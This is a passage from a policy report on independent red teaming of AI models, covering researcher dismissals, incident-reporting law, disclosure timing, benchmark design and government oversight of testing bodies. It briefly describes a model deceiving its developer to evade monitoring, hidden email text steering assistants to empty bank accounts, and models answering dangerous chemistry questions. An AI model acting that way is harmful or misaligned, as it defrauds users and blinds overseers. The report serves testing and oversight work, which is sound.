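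The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI began an investigation after a news site reported on 1 September that the company's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had messaged the outside researcher on Signal, a private messaging app, using disappearing messages.

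OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that it also had other reasons for the firings. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders say the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

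The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and sent him only a proposal from which he had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and that she opened the message by mistake and reported it immediately. In a joint letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they spoke to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

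OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it explained them to Fortune, which is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of the meeting. The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed agreements with METR and other assessors in November. Korbak also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups, though this would be difficult to measure.

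The law would probably not have protected the three even if they had shared evidence of danger. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to a private group or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as saying the law probably should not cover disclosures to outside safety groups.

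A network run by a public agency might offer employees more protection than METR can, because telling the agency could count as telling the government. The network's lawyers would need to confirm this in each country. The network should also agree in writing with each developer on which employees can talk to testers, what they can discuss and which app they can use. These rules would protect the employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

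### When a finding becomes an emergency

Authorities sometimes learn of a flaw when criminals are already using it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France handled a fictional case of this kind. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers.

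In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had helped fund, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them, and the developer had reasons to play down the danger. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had settled that beforehand.

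In the second round, a rival released a model with similar abilities and few safeguards. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone could run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, so the usual sequence of notice, limits and fix does not work. The remaining option is to protect the likely victims. The officials thought that specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a general warning.

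The exercises are weak evidence of how a real crisis would go, because the organisers wrote the officials' dependence on the developer into the scenario. They are better evidence of what officials wished they had prepared: agreed thresholds for escalation, their own technical experts, and a fixed arrangement for getting information from developers. Officials also saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to put pressure on a developer that would not share information.

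A standing roster could supply some of the missing expertise. If criminals were using a public model, two testers with ordinary accounts could probably find out within a day whether it gave the help the victims described. The government would still need the developer's records to find out who else was using the model.

### When must a developer report to the authorities?

Most red-team findings trigger no legal duty to report, because red teamers mostly find flaws and the laws in California and the EU are mostly about incidents. Longpre and colleagues distinguish a flaw, which makes a harmful or forbidden result possible, from an incident, in which something has already gone wrong in the real world.

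California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The act covers four kinds of incident:

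- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The act defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

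The last kind requires no injury, so it is the one a red teamer is most likely to come across. But it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. An embedded evaluator might therefore trigger the duty by finding deception in records of a company's everyday use of a model, but not by provoking it in a test.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to file an initial report on an infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. Article 73 of the act sets separate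 reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until at least December 2027.

In the invented pathogen case, Team A got useful advice on growing a harmless bacterium, but nobody was hurt, so the developer would have no duty to report it in either place. The developer would have that duty if someone later used the same trick to infect people. A network that wants governments to hear about dangerous flaws before anyone is hurt has to write a duty to report them into its own contracts. These contracts should also let testers go to the authorities without asking the developer first.

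### When should publication wait?

Publication should wait when the details would help someone cause serious harm and the developer has not yet had a fair chance to fix the flaw. Computer security researchers commonly give developers 90 days. A coordinating body could start with the same period and extend it if the developer shows progress or if several developers need to make the fix. Sinha and colleagues expect flaws without a complete fix to need longer.

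A deadline also protects the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who face an indefinite wait may publish anyway, and many already post jailbreaks on social media.

The body can disclose some parts of a finding while withholding others. It could announce at once that it had found a serious flaw in a product and that the developer was working on it. After the retest, it could describe the type of attack and how long the repair took. The exact prompts that helped someone grow a pathogen could stay secret indefinitely, particularly if they might work on a model whose weights are already public.

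Waiting to disclose a flaw can also be the wrong choice. If thieves are already using hidden text in emails to make AI assistants empty people's bank accounts, secrecy mainly keeps the victims uninformed. The body should tell users to disconnect the assistant from their bank the day it learns of the thefts, even if the developer needs another month to fix the flaw.

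## How do findings become repeatable tests?

A finding is usually a single conversation in which something went wrong. Even after the developer fixes the flaw, it may return in a later version of the model, and a network cannot call its testers back for every update. The network therefore needs a test that a program can run on each new version, and turning one conversation into a good test takes several steps.

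### From one wrong answer to a test

In an invented example, a tester tells a travel assistant that she is taking her mother to the Harbour Museum on Easter Monday for her 70th birthday, and asks when it closes. The assistant answers 5 pm. The museum's website gives no hours for public holidays, and the museum is closed on Easter Monday.

The network's staff first find out which details matter. They change one at a time and ask each new version 20 times. Without the mother and the birthday, the assistant still invents a closing time in 14 of 20 answers. With an ordinary Tuesday instead of Easter Monday, it gives the correct hours every time. Then they ask about a pharmacy that is closed for renovation, and the assistant invents hours for that too. So the assistant makes up opening hours when it cannot find them, and the flaw has little to do with museums or Easter.

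Next they write variants. Ten kinds of place, four reasons for the missing hours and three languages give 120 questions. The staff add 120 questions about places whose hours are on the website, because otherwise an assistant that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect score. They also give the assistant saved copies of the websites, because the museum could publish its holiday hours next week and change the right answer. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST similarly advises in its draft guidance that automated tests work best when the tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. NIST also tells evaluators to write down at the start what they want to measure and how they will use the results.

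The scoring rule has to put every answer in exactly one category. Here there are four: the assistant gives the right hours, admits that it cannot find them, invents them, or claims not to find hours that are on the page. Hedged answers, such as "Most museums close at five, so arrive by three," are hard to classify. The staff count this one as invented unless the assistant also says that it could not find the hours. Chemistry tests have the same difficulty, with higher stakes. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) has a separate category for models that reveal some of the relevant chemistry before refusing a request.

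The same test, *onepot-Bench 0*, shows how to combine the two halves of a score. It uses a geometric mean, which is the square root of the two rates multiplied together. An assistant that declined every question would get 100% on the unanswerable half and 0% on the other, so it would score zero rather than the 50% that an ordinary average would give.

Two people then grade the same 100 answers without talking to each other. Suppose each marks 20 as invented and they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who each handed out 20 such marks at random would agree on about 68. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. The graders achieved 22 of the 32 points of agreement available beyond chance, so their kappa is 0.69. The raw marks show the problem more clearly, because of the 25 answers that at least one grader marked as invented, both marked only 15. If most of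 the disputes are about hedged answers, the staff should rewrite the rule and have the graders try it on 100 new answers.

Once people agree on the marks, a language model can do most of the grading, but someone has to keep comparing its marks with theirs. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific help, argues that general-purpose graders lack expertise and judge specialist answers by superficial features. Some tests avoid this problem by leaving less to judgement. In Scale AI's *SciPredict*, models predict the results of experiments, and some questions are multiple-choice while others need a number within a range that experts set. The travel assistant could similarly fill in a form with a closing time or "not found". A program could mark the form without error, but customers ask their questions in conversation, and the assistant might be more careful when filling in a form.

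### Why part of the test has to stay secret

If the network publishes all 240 questions, they will probably end up in the web text that developers use to train new models. A later model could then reproduce the answers without having learned to indicate when it lacks information. A developer could also spoil the test in good faith by using the public questions to find and fix failures. Its assistant might then be careful about museum hours on Easter Monday but still invent hours for the pharmacy. In both cases, the score would overstate how much the assistant had improved. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, gives this as a reason for governments to have their own tests.

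The network might publish 60 questions as examples and keep 180 secret. It should put close variants of a question in the same set, because a public Portuguese version would reveal a secret English one. The two sets should also be equally difficult. Then, if a new assistant scores 97% on the public questions and 70% on the secret ones, the developer has probably trained it on the public ones.

Test questions become harder to keep secret the more they are used, because the developer could keep a copy whenever the network sends them to a model on the developer's servers. The network can forbid copying by contract, run the model on its own computers where the developer allows it, and replace some of the questions every year.

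Using recent material is a weaker protection. *SciPredict* draws only on papers that appeared online after 31 March 2025, which helps when testing models trained before then but not later ones. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces a November 2026 test based on 117 published papers and patents. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot rule out that the models had already seen this material.

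Tests also become less useful when models genuinely improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks they studied no longer reveal much about what new models can do, though a harder group still distinguishes between models. A network should therefore keep adding difficult questions, but it can keep the easy ones. If every assistant now passes the Easter Monday question, it is useless for ranking them, but it can still show whether an update has brought the flaw back.

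Outsiders cannot spot a badly written question or a wrong answer key in a secret test. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticises a reported American plan to keep even the criteria for testing models secret. It argues for withholding only the details that attackers could use. A network could follow this advice by publishing its method, scoring rule and sample questions, and letting a few outside reviewers see the rest.

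### What public programmes have built

American agencies have planned or built several tests of this kind, but the two most developed did not start from red teamers' findings.

The defence department's plan to turn the findings of its medical pilot into benchmark data sets is the closest to the process described here. The department's announcement, reprinted by OrangeSlices AI, gives no size, scoring rule or completion date for these data sets. Turning 800 findings into benchmarks would take a lot of work, since someone would have to merge the duplicates and clinicians would have to agree on what a good answer was. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, asks the department to set up a permanent repository of benchmarks, which could hold such data sets.

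DualChem, which Scale built in partnership with CAISSI, is further along. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected them, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale has kept the questions secret and tested roughly 30 leading models on them. The models got about half right on average, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected them to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, but found no such pattern.

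All these figures are Scale's own, and outsiders cannot rerun a secret test. But *CyberDualEval* (2026) found that models were also not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests in computer security. It used 430 tasks split into three phases, from analysing a vulnerability to writing an attack that exploits it. The similar result makes it less likely that the DualChem finding is a quirk of one set of questions.

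DualChem's accuracy score measures only indirectly how much a model helps a novice. A correct answer may be too technical for a beginner to use, or easy to find in a textbook. Team B's trial in the invented pathogen case addressed this by comparing people who had the model with people who had only a search engine. DualChem is much cheaper to repeat, so a network could run it on every new model and pay for a trial with people when the score rises sharply.

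NIST began a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Outside organisations give NIST a data set that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same scoring. NIST (2026) plans to publish the results by name, with measures of uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

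AITE is a long way from that. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST will accept very few additional tests in the first phase. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests require models to interpret images: 641 trials on tiny electronic devices called quantum dots, 10,000 on variations in the human genome and 3,000 on public emergencies. None tests whether a model resists an attacker. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others.

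The design would still suit a network, because a coordinating body could give NIST its secret opening-hours questions and let NIST run them on every model that developers submit. But NIST protects the data as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that is not classified, so classified questions about pathogens would have to be kept elsewhere.

As part of its work on the 13-model competition, CAISI arranged to receive data on the participants' attack strategies and planned to use the data to improve its own security tests.

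### How many flaws did both teams miss?

A network can write tests only for the flaws it knows about. The overlap between two teams' findings, as in the earlier case of Teams A and B, gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total number of flaws is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number they share, or 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered.

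The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared flaws, which is small. With 10 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimate would be 120, and with 15 it would be 80. Even if every assumption held, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The most doubtful assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the system has 200 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find and 160 are hard. The first team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 24 + 16 = 40 flaws. The second finds 45% and 7.5%, or 18 + 12 = 30. If they work independently, on average both teams will find about 11 of the same easy flaws and one of the same hard ones. These are the results in the example, so the formula would again estimate 100 flaws, and the teams would have missed 142 rather than the 42 that estimate implies.

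Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the coordinating body avoids duplication by sending one team to test English and the other Telugu, they will share few findings, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of hidden flaws. For this method to work, the body has to let both teams search the same areas. The developer must also leave flaws unfixed between the two searches, since the second team cannot find a flaw that no longer exists.

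Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. If staff count the museum and the pharmacy as separate flaws, they will miss an overlap and overestimate the total. Lumping every false statement together would create false overlaps and lead them to underestimate it. Removing incidental details first makes the matching much easier.

Some flaws are usually harder to find than others, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum, provided the two teams have searched the same areas and staff have matched their findings carefully. An estimate of 42 missing flaws is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of three is a poor reason to stop because more may remain.

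### What 300 clean attempts mean

Suppose the developer repairs the travel assistant, and the network then finds no invented hours in 300 independent attempts. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result less likely, so 1% is roughly the 95% upper limit. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

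If customers ask 200,000 such questions a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 2,000 invented answers a day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000, the network would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which is realistic for software but not for a team of people.

The limit holds only if the 300 attempts are independent. If they were 20 questions asked 15 times each, they would be good evidence about those 20 questions but much weaker evidence about any others. In the worst case, where the assistant always responds to a given question in the same way, the network would have only 20 independent attempts and the limit would be about 14%. According to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026), NIST's guidance on statistics also distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on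 similar questions in general.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attempt tested. A test in typed English that finds no failures does not show whether the system would fail in spoken Telugu. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested.

The 1% figure can be badly misleading when the users are attackers. Tourists don't usually try to make an assistant invent opening hours, but someone who wants help with a weapon will read each refusal and change the next prompt. If a model blocks 300 old jailbreaks, the network has learned only that those 300 no longer work. In the 13-model competition, attackers beat even the strongest model in about a third of the scenarios. A clean result would be more useful if five skilled people had spent three weeks adapting their attacks and failed. It wouldn't justify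 a percentage either, but the developer would learn roughly how much effort an attacker needs.

### Choosing the next assignments

Test results can help the coordinating body decide where to send people, but it should not simply send them wherever the failure rate is highest. Suppose a new version of the travel assistant invents museum hours in 1% of answers in English and 22% in Telugu. The body already knows about the Telugu problem, the developer has to fix it, and a program can check the repair. Another 20 testers asking about museums would add very little, but one Telugu speaker might spend three days finding out whether the assistant also invents other things, such as visa rules.

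People are more useful where there are no tests or where good results may be misleading. If the body has never tested spoken conversations, it should have a team explore them without a script. If the assistant withstands every known attack, skilled red teamers should try to invent new ones. If two teams' findings in English suggest that at least 42 flaws remain, a third team with a different background should look for them. If there is a large gap between public and secret scores, new questions are needed before anyone trusts the public score again.

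The possible harm also matters. A wrong dose could kill a patient, while a wrong museum closing time wastes a tourist's afternoon. The network may therefore be right to spend more time on a 1% failure rate for doses than on a 22% failure rate for closing times.

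## How much authority should government have?

A coordinating body may learn nothing if a developer refuses to take part in its tests, and only a government can force the developer to cooperate. But a government can bury an embarrassing result or cut the budget of the people who found it. So people who agree that outsiders should test AI systems still disagree about how much of the work government should control. The experience of the American and British institutes suggests that government should have a few strong powers, such as ordering a developer to give testers access, and that a body politicians cannot easily direct should do most of the everyday work.

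### Voluntary testing and government purchasing

Supporters of voluntary partnership can point to tests that have already happened. In May 2026 CAISSI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers frequently give the centre versions with weakened or missing safeguards, and it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. None of this required a new law. A company that expects help from its testers also has less reason to hide a weakness than one that expects a fine. Such cooperation can lead to quick repairs, as when OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day in 2025.

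The developers most worth testing may be the least likely to volunteer. If five companies open their models to testers and a sixth refuses, the public learns nothing about the sixth company's models, and that company faces no penalty.

In a 2024 memo for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, Spring and Bawa proposed that the government use its power as a customer to get AI systems tested. Independent red teamers would have to test every high-risk system before a federal agency bought it, and again while the agency was using it, so a developer that refused testing would lose the sale. NIST would write standards that bound contractors as well as agencies. Agencies would start within six months and publish as many results as they could within a year.

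The best argument for this plan is that a president could impose the rule quickly, without waiting for Congress, because the executive branch already decides what it buys. A developer could still refuse the test, but the government wouldn't buy its system.

But the plan covers only what the government buys. Suppose a company sells a tax agency a chatbot that only answers questions about tax forms, and sells the public a version that can also browse the web and send email. A test of the first would miss most of what could go wrong with the second. Spring and Bawa also chose not to discuss funding. In the invented pathogen case, the testers' fees came to about $400,000, which a small firm selling a $200,000 tool could not justify. Agencies would need to reserve such tests for large contracts, or share one test among everyone who buys the same product.

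### Licensed testers competing for work

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government set the goals and private companies work out how to reach them. They see two problems with the usual approaches. Legislators and officials struggle to turn a goal such as "no unfair discrimination" into technical requirements, and if they leave that job to industry, companies end up deciding questions that voters should settle, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress.

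In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, for example a maximum rate at which banks' AI systems may approve fraudulent transactions. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve that outcome, and it audits their work. Every bank then has to hire one. Besides testing AI systems, these regulators could write rules for their clients, monitor them and penalise violations.

The idea is attractive because private regulators would compete. A firm that invented a cheaper and more accurate way to sample a bank's transactions would win customers, so it would have a reason to invest in developing one. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers some repeated tests. Clark works at Anthropic, which these firms would regulate, but the argument does not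 depend on his employer.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create something similar for the most advanced AI models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, says the bill sets a single standard, that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. Licensed firms would compete to verify that developers meet it, and the government could revoke the licence of a firm whose work proved inadequate.

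Catastrophes are too rare to be a good basis for judging anyone's work. Fraud happens every day, so a government could tell within months which private regulator was better at preventing it. But suppose one verifier overlooks 5% of an AI model's dangerous flaws and another overlooks 40%. If neither has a client that causes a disaster in ten years, their records will look identical. The careless firm will probably charge less because it does less work, which gives developers a reason to choose it.

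The government could tell the two apart by using a practice model with known flaws, but it would need skilled staff of its own to build the model and judge the results. A regulatory market could therefore reduce the number of experts a government employs, but the government would still need some. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that the approach will not suit every circumstance.

### Audits, principles and rules

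A legal duty to be audited covers companies that would never volunteer. It also helps careful developers, who no longer fall weeks behind rivals that skip testing. And auditing firms can afford to train people if they know their customers have to come back every year.

Illinois passed the first American law requiring independent audits of developers of the most advanced AI models. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Similar laws in California and New York rely mostly on what developers write about themselves, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

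The audit required by the Illinois law has a narrow purpose. The law firm Akerman says it is meant to determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer that promised two days of outside red teaming would pass if the testers came for two days, while one that promised three months could fail if they left after ten weeks. But the law also requires developers to cover outside evaluations in their published safety plans, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so critics can at least compare the promises.

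Others think that the law should require developers to manage their risks but let them choose how. The concern raised at the RAND Europe workshop about weak tests done only to satisfy a mandate supports this view. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that a specific rule, such as an order to follow a named test protocol, gives developers certainty and is easy to enforce, but can soon become outdated and encourages box-ticking. A principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" lasts longer but is harder to enforce. They recommend starting mainly with principles and adding rules as people learn which practices work.

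Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives differ from the public interest. They therefore want regulators and outside parties to watch developers closely, and they call for governments to strengthen their regulators urgently. If a rule requires only that AI systems be "safe and secure" and leaves the method open, inspectors must be able to tell a thorough test from a weak one. That takes more expertise than enforcing a checklist, and the American testing centre has very little money.

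The two camps disagree less than they seem to. A law could require an independent test and set the conditions that make it useful, such as access to the model without its safeguards and the right to publish, while letting the testers choose their methods. The developer could not satisfy the law with a two-day exercise, and nobody would have to update a list of required attacks.

### What existing arrangements give red teamers

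Governments have already tried several of these approaches, with little benefit to independent red teamers. Most of the arrangements in the table help government staff, or auditors who check a developer's paperwork.

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Access | Money | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements, May 2026 | Yes | Models with weakened safeguards, for government experts | None for outsiders | None |
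| US tests of hacking ability, August 2026 | Yes | Whatever the developer agrees to | None announced | None announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | For an external auditor | Presumably fees from the company | None announced |
| Illinois audit law | No, if it is large enough | For an auditor who checks compliance | Fees from the developer | For the developer's employees |
| California's two laws | Yes | None guaranteed | Fees, if developers choose to hire | None for uninvited testers |
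| EU's AI Act | No, for the most powerful models | For experts the Commission appoints | Presumably fees from the Commission | For people who report breaches they learn of at work |

The August framework measures whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers can decline to take part. President Trump ordered it in June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished it by its deadline and began talks on the next steps.

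Signing the accord of 29 September was voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to an Associated Press report from that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An auditor under the accord might do serious work, but only if the company that hired it allowed it to.

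The Illinois audits have not started. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements for safety plans and audits take effect later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations" that have the right expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

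It is unclear how much red teaming these organisations will do. In its analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, the California State Assembly counted two kinds of work as an audit: checking whether a system complied with state law, and assessing it against an advanced safety standard. Only the second would be likely to involve attacking a model. But a coordinating body could still start its own roster from the state's lists, which would save some of the work of vetting firms.

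The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

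Under the EU AI Act, a red teamer appointed by the European Commission would have a legal right of access that no American tester has. But the Commission may order an evaluation only if a developer's documents leave doubt about whether it complies, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. The act therefore provides for occasional investigations, not the routine testing that a network would do.

### The record of CAISSI and AISI

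CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what AISI gets. METR raised about seven times CAISSI's annual funding in six months. At $400,000 a case in testers' fees, CAISSI's budwould pay for 25 cases and leave nothing for staff or computers. Yet an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, released in June, would have required the centre to certify every private verifier as well. It would also have required audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

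The centre also lacks stable leadership. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since filled in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. After these reports, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

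There is a reasonable case for bringing the centre's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy, because a small agency that finds a dangerous flaw does little good if nobody in power reads its report. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. Some observers think the change could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

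Critics fear that the White House could have findings altered or softened to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did. The centre's head is only acting and has another full-time job, and so is badly placed to resist a request to drop a paragraph.

In September 2026, AISI had plenty of money but no access to some of the models it wanted to test. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had tested another model in the series, GPT-6 Astra, before its release,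 so its access was not cut off completely.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, he said that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

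AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements, so Narayan's caution is justified. Although AISI has eight times CAISSI's money, it lost early access to several important models because of a request from a foreign government. It had no legal right to that access and regained it after lobbying.

### Which jobs need a government?

Three jobs are hard to do without public authority. Only a government can decide who sees its classified knowledge, such as what its weapons scientists know about pathogens. Only the law can make an unwilling developer give red teamers access to an unreleased model. And someone needs the legal power to restrict a model in an emergency, because a developer may be slow to switch off a product that earns it money.

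American law is weakest on emergencies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be a sensible addition, because an official whose only power is to ban a product will hesitate to use it over a flaw that might be harmless. An order to fix the flaw within 30 days is easier to justify.

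An independent body could do almost everything else. It could recruit and vet testers, assign them, check their findings, arrange retests and publish results. None of this requires the power to punish. A government could still pay for the work under a multi-year contract.

Suppose an independent body runs the tests in the invented pathogen case, and the developer refuses to supply the version without safeguards. Its testers can attack the finished product, but they cannot find out what information the underlying model contains. The body explains in writing what it needs and why, and asks a regulator to order access. The regulator gives the developer five working days to object, then issues the order. The independent testers then run their trial, and government scientists with security clearance ask the questions about real pathogens.

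If the results are alarming, the regulator, not the testers, decides whether to delay the release, because the regulator answers to elected politicians and a court can review its decision. The independent body publishes its own report either way, so an official who might prefer silence does not control it.

This division slows testing because each transfer between the two bodies takes time. A developer could also use the objection period to delay a test until after the launch, so the regulator would need the power to postpone the launch for as long as the objection delays the test.

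### Politicians, companies and rival governments

Establishing a testing centre in law would protect it from some kinds of political pressure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to do this for CAISSI and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the centre alone, but could still leave it without a permanent head, and Congress could still underfund it.

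A duty to publish would probably do more. The law could require every report to come out within 60 days unless a named official gives a written reason for the delay. A determined administration could still suppress reports, but if the centre finished 30 in a year and officials held back eight, members of Congress would know which eight to ask about.

Companies can capture a public body without bribing anyone, because officials may depend on developers for access and information and may hope to work for them later. President Trump's first two AI advisers in his second term came from technology investment. One of them, David Sacks, is also an outside participant in the new Super Intelligence Force, which will advise the president on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These appointments are not evidence of capture, and people who have never worked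 in the industry may not understand it. A network could still bar anyone with large investments in AI companies from its board and assign testers neutrally, as in the clearinghouse proposal.

Capture can also happen through a trade. The June draft offered audits of developers, but in return it would have barred states for three years from passing new laws on how companies build AI models. Trade unions and consumer groups objected. If the federal audits had proved weak, states could not have added stronger rules on the same subject. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is working on a version that would override only state laws that are less strict. That would remove much of the danger, because a state such as Illinois could keep its audits if they were tougher.

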